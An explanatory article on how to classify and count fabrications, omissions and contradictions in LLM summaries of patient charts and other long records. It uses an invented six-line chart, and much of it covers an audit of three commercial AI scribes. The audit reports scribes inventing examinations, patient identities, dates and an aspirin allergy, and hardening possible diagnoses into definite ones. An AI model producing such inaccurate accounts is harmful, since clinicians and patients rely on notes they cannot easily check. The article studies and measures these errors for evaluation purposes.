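# Fabrication, omission and contradiction in AI summaries of long records

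## The three kinds of error, shown on one short record

A large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, can summarize a long record in a page. Hospitals use LLMs to summarize patient charts, law firms use them for depositions and court files, and many kinds of offices use them for meeting transcripts. Ambient scribes, a related product, listen to a medical consultation and draft the clinical note. People use these summaries to avoid reading the full record, so errors in them can go unnoticed.

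The errors fall into three main kinds. A *fabrication* is a statement in the summary that the record does not support. An *omission* is a fact in the record that the summary needed for its purpose but left out. A *contradiction* is a conflict between the summary and the record, or between two statements in the summary. Researchers do not agree on these names. Many papers call a fabrication a hallucination, and some of those also count contradictions as hallucinations. The scoping review *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare* covered 21 sources and did not pool their numbers, partly because the sources defined hallucination differently.

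### One chart and one bad summary

Take an invented chart of six lines:

1. Woman, 71. Allergic to penicillin (facial swelling, 2014).
2. Atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat). On warfarin, a blood thinner, since 2021.
3. 3 March: nosebleed lasting two hours. Warfarin stopped.
4. 3 March: cough and fever. Possible pneumonia. Chest X-ray requested, no result yet.
5. 3 March: kidney function down since January. Do not give ibuprofen.
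6. Repeat kidney test due in one week.

And a summary of it, meant for the doctor who will see her next:

> Woman of 71 with atrial fibrillation, seen after a nosebleed. Warfarin stopped on 3 March. Heart scan normal. Possible pneumonia, chest X-ray requested. Do not give ibuprofen. Plan: continue warfarin, repeat kidney test in one week.

The heart scan is a fabrication. The chart has no scan of any kind in it, though the invention is plausible, since doctors often scan the hearts of patients with atrial fibrillation. Suppose she really did have a normal scan at some other hospital. The statement would still be a fabrication, because the next doctor cannot trace it to anything. Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025), in *HALOGEN*, a benchmark of 14 language models, apply the same rule to summaries: a fact that the source text does not entail is a hallucination even if it happens to be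 true. (They use the word "fabrication" for something else, an error with no basis, right or wrong, in the model's training data.)

A fabrication can also contain a good deal of truth. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) audited three commercial ambient scribes and found physical-examination results in notes of telephone consultations. During one call, the clinician said that an examination would come at this point but was impossible. The note still had a physical-examination section describing the patient's rash, which was real but which nobody had examined.

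The missing penicillin allergy is an omission, and a serious one here, because doctors often treat pneumonia with amoxicillin, which is a penicillin. The summary also doesn't give the length of the nosebleed or the year she started warfarin, but these don't count as omissions because the next doctor can manage without them.

The remaining error is an internal contradiction, because the summary includes both "warfarin stopped" and "continue warfarin." Line 3 of the chart shows which statement is wrong.

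### Why each error needs its own check

To verify the claim about the heart scan, a checker searches the record for support. This takes seconds for six lines and may take an hour for a thousand pages, but in both cases the checker knows from the claim what to look for.

An omission gives the checker no such starting point, because it leaves no text to point at (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*). The checker has to decide first what the summary needed to contain, then look for each item. Human reviewers face the same difficulty. *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* (Biro, Handley and colleagues, 2025) points out that a clinician can recognize an addition on the page but has to remember the visit to notice that something is missing, which gets harder after seeing several more patients.

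Whether a missing detail counts as an omission also depends on who the summary is for. For a billing clerk, the missing allergy might not count. *DIAL-SUMMER* (Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues, 2026), a study of dialogue summaries, treats hallucinations as plainly right or wrong but incompleteness as a grey area, because what is "necessary" depends on the user. It avoids that judgement by applying two mechanical rules. The milder rule requires a summary to acknowledge every turn of the conversation, and the much harsher one requires it to include every detail. Of the same 192 summaries by Llama-3.3-70B, 30% failed the milder rule and 73% failed the harsher one.

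To find an internal contradiction, the checker compares the summary's claims with each other and needs the record only to resolve any conflict. The work is small but grows faster than the summary, since ten claims make 45 pairs and twenty make 190. A summary can pass this check even if every claim in it is wrong. If the model had written only "continue warfarin", nothing else in the summary would have contradicted it.

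### Precision and recall

Two standard measures quantify these errors. *Precision* is the share of the summary's claims that the record supports. *Recall* is the share of the required facts that the summary contains. Recall is also called *coverage* when the list of required facts is fixed in advance.

The summary above breaks into ten claims: she is a woman of 71; she has atrial fibrillation; she had a nosebleed; warfarin stopped on 3 March; her heart scan was normal; she may have pneumonia; someone has requested a chest X-ray; she must not have ibuprofen; warfarin continues; she needs a kidney test in one week. The chart supports eight of them. Now suppose a doctor lists six facts that the next doctor needs: the penicillin allergy, the atrial fibrillation, the end of warfarin on 3 March, the possible pneumonia, the warning against ibuprofen and the kidney test. The summary contains five.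 Small edits move the two measures separately:

| Version of the summary | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| As written | 8/10 = 80% | 5/6 = 83% |
| Heart scan deleted | 8/9 = 89% | 5/6 = 83% |
| Allergy added, heart scan left in | 9/11 = 82% | 6/6 = 100% |
| Only "Warfarin stopped on 3 March" | 1/1 = 100% | 1/6 = 17% |

The last row shows why precision is unreliable on its own, because a model can reach 100% by writing almost nothing. A model can also reach 100% coverage by copying out the whole chart, which would score 100% on precision too but wouldn't save the reader any time.

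Neither precision nor coverage detects that the summary contradicts itself. "Continue warfarin" lowers precision by one claim, but only because the chart contradicts it. "Warfarin stopped" still counts fully towards coverage, although a doctor who has only the summary can't tell which statement is correct. Both measures also weight all items equally, so a wrong age counts as much as a wrong blood thinner, even though the wrong drug is more dangerous.

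Published hallucination rates are often one minus precision. Ravichander and colleagues score a response by the share of its facts that their verifier cannot support, and *Voice-Based Structured Nursing Documentation Using Automatic Speech Recognition and Large Language Models* defines its hallucination rate as the complement of claim-level precision. By either definition, the worked summary has a hallucination rate of 20%, made up of one fabrication and one contradiction. Omission rates need a different denominator. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, reported hallucinations as a share of the sentences in the note and omissions as a share of the sentences in the transcript, so it would make no sense to add the two percentages.

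### Three senses of "contradiction"

A *contradiction with the record* is a statement that the record shows to be false, such as "continue warfarin", which line 3 contradicts. An *internal contradiction* is a conflict between two statements in the same summary. The two often occur together. One of the scribe notes that Fox and colleagues audited attributed a maternal grandmother's breast cancer to the mother, although the note's history section correctly attributed it to the grandmother.

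An *inherited conflict* comes from the record itself. If the chart had a seventh line, "5 March, pharmacy list: warfarin 5 mg daily", it would conflict with the entry that stopped warfarin on 3 March. Someone may have restarted the drug, or the pharmacy may never have heard that it was stopped. A summary with only "on warfarin" resolves the disagreement without telling the reader, and it passes a search for support because line 7 supports it. A summary that repeats both entries as bare facts also passes, but it contradicts itself. A better version would be: "Warfarin stopped 3 March; pharmacy list of 5 March still shows it." Both halves are true because each describes a dated entry. Ramnath and colleagues set a similar standard for dialogue summaries. They use "viewpoint distortion" for the error of presenting a speaker's claim as established fact.

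Mistakes in the source can reach the summary in the same way. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* tested whether 20 interpreter mistakes, planted in five scripted Spanish–English consultations, appeared in the notes of two scribes, one of which used GPT-4o. The audio contained both the original words and the faulty translation, so the test comes close to an inherited conflict, at least for a scribe that can follow both languages.

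Ramnath and colleagues object to "contradiction" as a category because, in an earlier scheme for dialogue summaries, a sentence with a wrong name or a wrong tense could also count as a contradiction, so the labels overlapped. The objection is fair for labels that name the causes of errors. It has less force when the label records which comparison exposes the error, because a wrong name and a wrong tense can then both be contradictions with the record without confusion.

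### Intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination

Much of the older literature divides errors differently. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) had annotators mark every part of a summary that the source did not support. The summaries were single sentences that journalists and four systems, all far weaker than current LLMs, had written about 500 BBC articles. An *intrinsic* hallucination misuses material from the source. For example, one article mentioned Sadiq Khan and the office of London mayor, and a system wrote "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan". An *extrinsic* hallucination adds material that is not in the source, such as the name "Nigel" for a politician called Zac Goldsmith.

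The terms later changed meaning. *Challenges in Domain-Specific Abstractive Summarization and How to Overcome them* (2023) defines an intrinsic hallucination as one that contradicts the source and an extrinsic one as a fact that the source cannot verify. If an article reports an earthquake in 2020, moving it to 2015 is intrinsic and mentioning a flood is extrinsic. In the worked summary, "continue warfarin" is intrinsic and the heart scan is extrinsic under both definitions. The definitions differ on a sentence like "pneumonia has reduced her kidney function". Everything in it comes from the chart, so it is intrinsic for Maynez and colleagues, but the chart neither states nor rules out the link, so it is extrinsic by the 2023 definition. Comparing intrinsic rates across papers therefore requires knowing which definition each one used.

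Neither version covers omission, because both start from words that appear in the summary. Maynez and colleagues told their annotators to judge only hallucinations and ignore other aspects of the summary's quality. This was reasonable for one-sentence news summaries, which have to leave out nearly everything. The researchers also saw that a summarizer could easily exploit a check for support alone by copying the document's first sentence, which always passes because the document entails it. Their remedy was to pair such a check with a comparison against a human-written summary.

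They were also more tolerant of true additions than a hospital should be. They accepted a hallucination if it was factually correct and improved the summary, and the journalists' own sentences were full of such background. A newspaper reader can look up the year of an election, but the doctor reading about a normal heart scan has only the chart to rely on, so the stricter rule makes more sense for records of this kind.

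### The four classes in clinical audits

Recent audits of AI scribes often sort errors into four classes, following a patient-safety classification for generative AI that Hose and colleagues published in 2025. Biro and colleagues used the scheme on notes from two commercial scribes, and their examples show how it works in practice:

| Class | Meaning | Example from the audit | On the worked chart |
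|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | The note leaves out key information | An ear examination without left or right | No penicillin allergy |
| Addition | The note contains inappropriate or irrelevant extra information | A drug for flare-ups that the patient had not mentioned | "Heart scan normal" |
| Wrong output | The note is incorrect | Contrast dye linked to the wrong test | "Continue warfarin" |
| Irrelevant or misplaced text | The text is correct but does not belong there | A long passage on steroid injections that did not matter | The allergy, if it stood under "social history" |

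*Exploring Ambient Artificial Intelligence to Enhance Learning and Feedback*, a study of handoffs from the operating room to intensive care, uses the same four classes, as does the audit by Fox and colleagues. Unlike the intrinsic–extrinsic split, this scheme has a separate class for omission. It also covers text that is true but in the wrong place, which matters in a chart because a doctor about to prescribe may look only under "allergies".

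The audit by Fox and colleagues groups notes that contradict themselves with wrong doses, denials turned into reports, and possibilities written as facts, all under "wrong output". A total for that class therefore doesn't show how many of the errors a reader could have caught without opening the record.

One of their cases did not fit the scheme. A clinician proposed a thumb splint (a "thumb spica"), then immediately changed to an arm brace, but the note read "Thumb spica applied". The scribe had neither invented the splint nor dropped a "not". Under the definitions used here, the error is a contradiction with the record, provided the checker reads as far as the retraction. The evidence for a new class of error is thin, because all the findings come from one consultation and amount to about two distinct errors.

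### A dropped "not" and a dropped "possibly"

Suppose the summary had "Give ibuprofen" where the chart has "Do not give ibuprofen". Although the model left out words, this is a contradiction rather than an omission, because the reader ends up with a statement that the chart shows to be false. The summary's precision falls from 80% to 70%, and its coverage falls from 83% to 67% because the warning is now missing as well.

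Studies have classified real errors of this kind differently. GPT-4 reported a positive HINTS exam, a bedside test of eye movements in dizzy patients, when the exam had been negative. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* classifies this as an inaccuracy, separate from hallucination. *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation* lists "negation" as a type of hallucination. In *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, a scribe turned a prawn allergy into "nil known", which the study counted as a commission error, meaning wrong rather than missing content. That seems right, because a careful doctor may still ask about allergies if the note doesn't mention them, but is less likely to ask after reading "nil known".

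A summary might shorten "possible pneumonia" in line 4 of the chart to "pneumonia", an error that is harder to classify. The added certainty is a fabrication, because nothing in the chart supports an established diagnosis. It is not a contradiction, because the X-ray result is still outstanding and the chart does not show the diagnosis to be false. "Pneumonia confirmed on X-ray" would contradict the chart, because there is no X-ray result yet.

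*AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) has useful labels for these cases. An LLM judge, a model that checks another model's output, marks an unconfirmed diagnosis as *hardened* if the summary presents it as established, *carried* if it remains uncertain, and *dropped* if the summary omits it or mentions it only as ruled out. The judge must quote the words that name the condition and may not infer it from symptoms or treatment. The one drawback is that *dropped* covers both an omission, where the summary leaves the diagnosis out, and a contradiction, where it falsely says the diagnosis was ruled out.

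Hardening is common. *Possible or Definite?* (2026) tested three LLMs on 1,200 clinical documents and found that, with an ordinary prompt, each kept the original level of certainty less than half the time. Roughly two in five of the statements that survived summarizing or revision came out as definite. A more guarded prompt helped only slightly. Clinicians also harden statements. Fox and colleagues compared clinician-written notes with the transcripts behind them and found "i think you've got a little contusion" written up as a definite diagnosis. If the list of required facts includes "pneumonia" without the original uncertainty, a coverage score gives the hardened summary full credit.

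## Fixing the counting rule before counting errors

The summary of the six-line chart has three errors: the invented heart scan, the instruction to continue warfarin, and the missing penicillin allergy. Its error rate can range from 8% to 100%, depending on what the reviewer counts and what they divide by.

| What the reviewer counts | Result |
|---|---|
| Summaries with at least one error | 1 of 1 = 100% |
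| Summary sentences with an unsupported claim | 2 of 6 = 33% |
| Omissions among all errors | 1 of 3 = 33% |
| Unsupported claims | 2 of 10 = 20% |
| Required facts missing from the summary | 1 of 6 = 17% |
| Chart sentences with a required fact that the summary lacks | 1 of 12 = 8% |

All six figures are correct. The two results of 33% are unrelated, and the last two rows describe the same missing allergy.

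The unit matters even more across many summaries. If ten summaries of ten claims each contain ten wrong claims in total, the claim-level error rate is 10% wherever the errors fall. But the share of summaries with an error is 100% if each summary has one, and 10% if a single summary has all ten. The share also depends on length. If every claim independently had a 2% chance of being wrong, a summary of 10 claims would contain an error 18% of the time (1 − 0.98¹⁰) and a summary of 50 claims 64% of the time. A product that writes longer summaries can therefore look worse per summary while being just as accurate per claim.

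Reviewers also differ in what they count as an error. A stricter reviewer of the same summary might count two more omissions, because it leaves out the cough and fever, and also the fall in kidney function that explains the warning about ibuprofen. That would raise the total from three errors to five, and the share that are omissions from 33% to 60%.

Published studies use units at least as varied as these. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* counts errors per data point and reports 46 in 2,160, or 2%. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* records only whether a product made a given type of error at least once, and all six products made omissions. Biro and colleagues found 127 errors in 44 notes, an average of 2.9 per note, and 70% of the notes had at least one error.

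### A census of three AI scribes

The best evidence on how much the counting rule matters is the audit that Fox and colleagues published in August 2026, because they counted errors and then tested their counting method. They ran the same 142 consultations through three commercial scribes (A, B and C). Of the consultations, 57 were recordings of UK clinicians with actors as patients, 45 were simulated US visits, and the team wrote the other 40. Scribe A wrote two notes per consultation, from two templates, and the total came to 565 notes.

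Claude Opus 5 searched every note twelve times and found 13,678 candidate errors. Eleven of the searches each looked for one particular kind of error, and the other looked for anything else. The same model rated 5,898 candidates as important enough to pursue, and these went to a panel of two models, Claude Opus 5 again and GPT-5.5. Each read the full transcript and note, with instructions to reject the candidate if there was any defensible way to do so. Both models accepted 423 candidates and both rejected 4,663. They split on the other 812, and a third model, GPT-5.4, upheld 195 of those. That left 618 verified findings, about one in ten of the candidates sent to the panel.

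Of the 565 notes, 177 had at least one verified finding, or 31.3% (95% confidence interval 27.0% to 35.6%). The median note had none and the worst had 18. Several searches could report the same mistake, so the 618 verified findings are not all distinct errors. Fox and colleagues estimated about 265 distinct errors by having a model group the findings that one correction would fix. A cruder grouping by similar wording gave between 352 and 529. Duplicates don't affect the 31.3% because each note counts once, however many findings it has.

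Of the 618 findings, 33.5% were wrong output, 29.3% additions, 23.1% omissions and 7.4% irrelevant or misplaced text. The remaining 6.6% matched none of the keywords that the team used for sorting. The five largest clusters were these:

| Cluster | Findings | Distinct errors (estimate) | Consultations | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allergies and medication | 111 | 47 | 33 | Ibuprofen became nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug that nobody had mentioned |
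| Invented name or sex | 93 | 49 | 34 | A patient with an inaudible name became "Gemzar", a chemotherapy brand |
| Working diagnosis missing | 53 | 32 | 22 | The clinician suggested gastroenteritis, and the note had only the advice |
| Invented calendar dates | 44 | 20 | 17 | "Yesterday" became 9 August 2026 |
| Examinations that never happened | 42 | 13 | 10 | Findings "observed" during a telephone call |

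Even this ranking depends on what counts as one error, because invented identities rank above medication errors once duplicates are merged. The missing diagnoses all came from Scribe A, in both of its templates, which suggests a fault in that product's note format. In the most alarming medication case, a patient with chest pain gave an inaudible answer about allergies, and the note recorded an allergy to aspirin, a standard emergency treatment for a heart attack.

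It is uncertain how far the 31.3% rate applies to a real clinic. The scribes had no patient records, and a hospital system would normally supply the name, sex and date. Excluding invented identities and dates lowers the rate to 24.8%. The rate also varies with the material, from 43.4% of notes on the UK recordings to 13.5% on ten scenarios that an author wrote without knowing which traps the other scenarios contained. The three scribes' rates were 21.3%, 40.4% and 42.3%, but Fox and colleagues decline to rank them, partly because Scribe A received a transcript while B and C received audio.

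Two clinicians checked samples without knowing which candidates the panel had accepted. One, an author of the study, upheld 20 of 21 verified findings. The other, who had no part in the study, upheld 12 of 12. This is decent evidence that few of the 618 are false alarms. But the samples also included 13 candidates that the panel had rated important and then rejected, and the clinicians judged all 13 to be genuine errors. Together they judged 45 of 46 items genuine. Either nearly everything they saw was a real error, or clinicians tend to agree when shown a suspected error. The samples contained no deliberately false candidates that could distinguish between these explanations. Fox and colleagues sell evaluation tools, though they used none of their own products here and released their prompts and verdicts.

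### Changing only the review instruction

For the test of the instrument, Fox and colleagues took about a fifth of the notes, 115 of them, with 1,295 candidates. Claude Opus 5 reviewed these candidates again with the same notes, transcripts and settings, but with a lenient instruction in place of the strict one. It now had to accept a candidate if a reasonable reviewer would want it corrected, "even if it is minor, arguable, or a matter of documentation practice". Because the team had stored each model's original vote, they could compare four standards on identical candidates:

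| Review standard | Candidates accepted | Notes with at least one | Omissions among those accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, strict | 121 (9.3%) | 27.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5.5, strict | 230 (17.8%) | 54.8% | 33.9% |
| Full panel, strict | 134 (10.3%) | 27.8% | 23.9% |
| Claude Opus 5, lenient | 1,023 (79.0%) | 96.5% | 28.2% |

The new instruction raised the share of accepted candidates from 9.3% to 79.0%. Claude changed its verdict on 902 candidates, all from rejection to acceptance. The second model and the tiebreak added only one percentage point to the share Claude accepted alone, a difference that chance could explain.

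The choice of model affected candidates less than the instruction did, but it greatly affects the headline figure. Under the same strict instruction, GPT-5.5 flagged 54.8% of notes and Claude flagged 27.8%. The figure of "one note in three" is therefore close to Claude's result. A team using only GPT-5.5 would have reported, with equal justification, that more than half of the notes were faulty.

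The 8.5-fold increase reflects the low starting rate of 9.3% as much as the leniency, since a rate that low cannot grow more than about elevenfold. The difference of 69.7 percentage points is the more reliable figure. The two instructions were also deliberately set far apart, and they pose somewhat different questions. An auditor following the strict one judges whether the discrepancy is real and correctly described, while one following the lenient one judges whether it is worth reporting to the note's author. Two auditors who each tried to be reasonable would probably produce rates closer together than these.

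The experiment also does not establish which rate is right. The clinicians accepted all 13 rejected candidates, which suggests that ordinary medical judgement is closer to the lenient end, at least for candidates that look important. But the sample was small and left out the candidates that the panel had considered minor.

Vendors' measured error rates for their own products also vary widely with how errors are counted. Fox and colleagues cite one vendor whose flagged rate fell from 35.2% to 9.1% on the same notes when its team counted clinically reasonable inferences as supported. Another vendor reported errors in 24.4% of its notes when an automated reviewer checked them and in 6.2% when clinicians checked them unaided.

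### What the strict rule rejects

Under the strict instruction, the reviewer must reject a candidate error if it is only a paraphrase, a medical synonym, a standard abbreviation, a normal convention of note-writing or a justified clinical inference. The reviewer must also reject it if the model that proposed it misquoted the transcript or misdescribed the problem, or if it makes no clinical difference. When uncertain, the reviewer must reject the candidate.

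On the worked chart, a strict reviewer would reject the complaint about the missing cough and fever, because the next doctor already learns what matters from "possible pneumonia". The reviewer would probably also reject the complaint about kidney function, since a repeat kidney test and a ban on ibuprofen imply the problem. Nobody can defend the heart scan this way. The strict reviewer counts three errors and the lenient one counts five.

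This strictness makes sense because an audit that reports 618 errors in a product is much more useful if almost nobody can dispute them. But it also means that errors which are easy to prove are accepted far more often than errors which require judgement. In Fox and colleagues' full census, the panel accepted 32.2% of candidates about wrong doses or measurements and 24.6% of those about fabricated content, but only 6.1% of omissions, 5.2% of complaints about text under the wrong heading, and 4.5% of cases where a plan or possibility had become something done or definite. This last kind of error, hardening, includes a "possible pneumonia" that becomes "pneumonia", and is probably the one the census understates most.

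Under the lenient instruction, these differences largely disappeared. Misplaced text changed the most, with acceptance on the sampled notes rising from 4.3% to 88.5%. Most reviewers would want such text moved, but almost all of it is defensible.

A low acceptance rate for omissions could mean that the scribes rarely left out anything important, or that the panel was rejecting real omissions. To find out, the team had GPT-5.5 re-examine 40 omission candidates that the panel had rejected. It classified 17 as immaterial and 9 as unnecessary in that kind of note. One candidate was false because the transcript never contained the supposedly missing fact. GPT-5.5 judged 3 to be real omissions, but the physician author, who reviewed them blind, agreed with the panel.

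In the other 10, the panel had rejected the omission because the fact appeared elsewhere in the note. Whether that is fair depends on how people read notes. If the penicillin allergy is listed under "social history", a reviewer who looks only under "allergies" will call it missing, while one who accepts a fact anywhere in the note will not. Published annotation schemes differ on which rule to use, and Fox and colleagues know of no earlier audit that measured the effect of the choice. Their own figure, a quarter of the rejected omissions, is uncertain, because a pilot with 15 rejections found no such cases and the physician author could judge only one of the three cases shown to that author.

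The panel does not seem to have been biased against accepting omissions. Among candidates it rated highly important, it accepted 15.3% of omissions and 15.7% of candidates overall. It just considered fewer omissions important.

### Why other audits find so many more omissions

Omissions made up 23.1% of the errors in the census, but between 54% and 86% in three earlier audits. The earlier teams looked for errors in quite different ways.

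In the audit by Biro and colleagues, medical residents read the doctor's part of a scripted visit aloud, then reviewed the scribe's draft and flagged whatever they thought was wrong. *Using ChatGPT-4 to Create Structured Medical Notes From Audio Recordings* (Kernberg, Gold and Mohan, 2024) used a checklist. Clinical experts listed the facts that a good note of each of 14 simulated visits should contain, and two raters marked each fact as correct, wrong or missing in notes that ChatGPT-4 had written from a one-line prompt. *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms* (Anderson, Mohan and colleagues, 2025) graded five scribes with checklists from that study, so the two studies' results are not fully independent.

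Fox and colleagues add an audit with a different denominator. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) had 31 physicians at one Californian health system assess 356 draft notes from their own clinics in the summer of 2024.

| Audit | Omissions as a share of errors | Another rate from the same audit |
|---|---|---|
| Biro and colleagues, product A | 83% | 3.0 errors per note |
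| Biro and colleagues, product B | 54% | 2.8 errors per note |
| Kernberg and colleagues | 86.3% | 23.6 errors per case |
| Anderson and colleagues | 76.3% | 26.3% of checklist items wrong or missing |
| Taylor and colleagues | 45% | 18% of notes with an omission |
| Fox and colleagues | 23.1% | 15.4% of notes with an omission |

Reviewers who use a checklist tend to find omissions, because a note can leave out any item on the list. Kernberg and colleagues give the example of a note that didn't mention the patient's lack of appetite. A reviewer told to count only material omissions might well ignore it. Another of their examples, a note that left out the recommendation to admit a patient with pneumonia to hospital, would count as an error under any standard.

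Fox and colleagues attribute their low share of omissions mainly to their strict panel, and their counts partly support this. Their dedicated search for omissions produced 1,284 candidates, and the panel accepted 78. If the panel had accepted omissions at the same rate as fabrications, it would have accepted about 316, and omission would have been the largest class.

But Fox and colleagues' experiment doesn't show that the review standard explains the whole gap. Omissions made up 31.1% of the candidates in the sample, so a reviewer who accepted every candidate would have reported an omission share of 31.1%. The lenient review produced a share of 28.2%, and the highest share under any of the four standards was 33.9%, still 20 percentage points below the lowest published figure. Most of the gap must come from differences in what the searchers looked for, the products, or the consultations.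 Fox and colleagues acknowledge that they varied only the review and not the search.

They also suggest that differences between instruments could explain the spread among the published audits, since the highest omission share there is 1.6 times the lowest and their own four standards differ by a factor of 1.5. Comparing shares understates how much the audits differ. In the experiment, reviewers accepted between 0.29 and 0.51 omissions for every error of another kind, while the published audits range from 1.2 to 6.3. The two products in Biro and colleagues' audit are also 29 points apart under the same procedure, so some products do leave out more than others.

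The gap narrows when the audits count notes. In Taylor and colleagues' data 18% of notes had an omission, and in the census 15.4% did. As a share of errors, omissions were 45% and 23.1%, a gap of 22 points. Unlike the share of notes with an omission, the share of errors depends on how many other kinds of error the reviewers found. The twelve searches by Fox and colleagues, several of them for inventions and wrong details, therefore lower it even if the number of omissions stays the same.

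The agreement does not confirm either figure. Taylor and colleagues asked each physician whether the draft lacked something that he or she would have included without the AI, so the standard depended on personal habit. The physicians answered from memory, typically about four hours after the visit, and took a median of 38 seconds to enter an assessment. They were also volunteers, and the product they assessed was two years older than most of the notes in the census. The census figure depends just as much on its strict panel, since GPT-5.5 alone accepted more errors, and a larger share of them were omissions. Counting notes removes one obstacle to comparison, but Biro and colleagues' audit, which found an error in 70% of notes, shows that the result still depends on the review standard.

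### How far reviewers agree with each other

If two reviewers with the same instructions disagree, part of any error rate depends on who did the reviewing. Raw agreement can hide this when both reviewers reject most candidates, because they will often agree by chance. The two models on Fox and colleagues' panel agreed on 86.2% of candidates, with Claude rejecting 90.6% and GPT-5.5 rejecting 81.3%. Two reviewers rejecting candidates at random at those rates would still agree about 75% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Here it is (86.2 − 75.4) ÷ (100 − 75.4) = 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

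Clinicians may also disagree about which errors are real. Fox and colleagues cite a vendor's study in which ten clinicians judged whether flagged documentation errors were genuine, and their chance-corrected agreement was only 0.24. A clinician's judgment is therefore an unreliable standard for testing an automated reviewer.

Many evaluations have clinicians rate the whole note instead of counting errors, usually with the nine-item Physician Documentation Quality Instrument (PDQI-9). Raters give a note 1 to 5 points each for being up to date, accurate, thorough, useful, organized, comprehensible, succinct, synthesized and internally consistent, for a total between 9 and 45. Fox and colleagues cite a test in which two raters scored each of 220 emergency-department notes, some written by human scribes and some by physicians alone. The correlation between the raters' totals was 0.07, which means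 there was almost no relationship between them. The raters had not been trained to use the scale, which may partly explain the result.

The scale has done little better on AI notes. *A Bilingual Arabic-English Ambient AI Scribe for Clinical Documentation* used a modified version, and its two groups of evaluators scored within one point of each other on 96% to 100% of notes, depending on the item. But the intraclass correlation, which measures whether evaluators agree on which notes are better, ranged from −0.07 to 0.35. For "free from hallucination", the scores were identical 74.5% of the time and the correlation was zero. In *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer of Patients*, residents rated summaries of 31 calls about heart-attack patients. Their scores matched exactly 62% of the time, with an average kappa of 0.19.

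High agreement and low correlation can easily occur together. If nearly every note gets a 4 or a 5, raters will almost always be within a point of each other, even if each one picks between the two at random. Correlation would also be low if the notes were very similar in quality, because raters would have little to distinguish. Either way, scores like these can't show which of two good scribes fabricates less.

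A more basic limitation of the PDQI-9 is that its designers did not intend it to check whether specific components are present or absent, according to *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes*. A reader can't tell from a 4 for "thorough" that the penicillin allergy is missing.

*Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025) introduced a separate scale, the PDSQI-9, for summaries written by LLMs. Its reliability test used an intraclass correlation for the average of several raters. The test measured only consistency, so one rater could be harsher than another throughout without lowering the result. Averaging raises the coefficient. If single raters reach 0.35, the mean of five raters reaches 5 × 0.35 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.35) = 0.73. The higher figure suits a project that will always use five raters, but it would overstate reliability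 in a hospital where a single doctor scores each note, so reliability coefficients, like error rates, should be reported with their counting rule.

### What to state beside an error rate

NHS England already requires organizations that adopt an AI scribe to obtain the supplier's rate of errors and omissions, according to Fox and colleagues, but the guidance supplies no standard for calculating it. The Coalition for Health AI offers part of one. CHAI's *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework* writes out the numerator and denominator of its preference rate for AI summaries, and asks evaluators to report correctness, completeness and safety separately. For a rate to be comparable with anyone else's, an evaluation needs to give at least the following:

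- The raw counts and the unit, such as "177 of 565 notes" or "2 of 10 claims", and whether repeated reports of one error count once.
- How the reviewers searched, and for what. Fox and colleagues did not look for errors in drug and code terminology or for stigmatizing language, and they rightly call these unmeasured and not zero.
- The review instruction word for word, including what happens in cases of doubt and whether a fact in the wrong section counts as present.
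- Any threshold of importance. Fox and colleagues found a vendor whose 90.2% capture rate treats missing information as a defect only if it is major or critical, which the number itself gives no hint of.
- Who or what did the reviewing, with model versions, and how well the reviewers agreed after correction for chance.
- What the summarizer had to work with (audio or text, with or without the patient's record) and the date or version of the product.
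- A confidence interval that treats notes from the same consultation as related, because a confusing conversation can spoil several notes at once.

It also helps to count errors in human-written notes the same way. Fox and colleagues did not, so their census cannot show whether AI scribes make more errors than clinicians. They cite a vendor's comparison that found hallucinations in 31% of AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes for the same visits. The AI did worse, but readers who saw only the 31% would have greatly overestimated the difference.

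A hospital can run the released census method on its own consultations. Model calls cost about $530 for all 565 notes, and most of the effort goes into playing the audio to the scribes in real time. However, a small run gives imprecise rates. With 115 notes, the rate of 27.8% had an interval from 20.5% to 36.6%, too wide to separate two products whose true rates differ by ten points.

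## Finding fabrications by checking each claim

The figure "2 of 10 claims" came from reading a six-line chart in full. For a chart of a thousand pages, a checker needs a procedure that other people can repeat. The usual procedure has four steps, all of which an LLM can do: split the summary into claims, retrieve the passages of the record relevant to each claim, judge the claim against those passages, and add up the verdicts.

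For the summary of the 71-year-old woman, the result looks like this:

| Claim | Relevant lines of the chart | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| She is a woman of 71 | 1 | Supported |
| She has atrial fibrillation | 2 | Supported |
| She had a nosebleed | 3 | Supported |
| Warfarin stopped on 3 March | 2, 3 | Supported |
| Her heart scan was normal | None | Unsupported |
| She may have pneumonia | 4 | Supported |
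| Someone has requested a chest X-ray | 4 | Supported |
| She must not have ibuprofen | 5 | Supported |
| Warfarin continues | 2, 3 | Contradicted |
| She needs a kidney test in one week | 6 | Supported |

Sentences need to be split into claims because one sentence can be partly right and partly wrong. In "Plan: continue warfarin, repeat kidney test in one week", the first instruction contradicts the record and the second is correct, so a single verdict on the whole sentence would be wrong about one of them. The splitter also has to keep qualifiers and dates. If it shortens "possible pneumonia" to "she has pneumonia", the judge will reject a claim that the summary never made.

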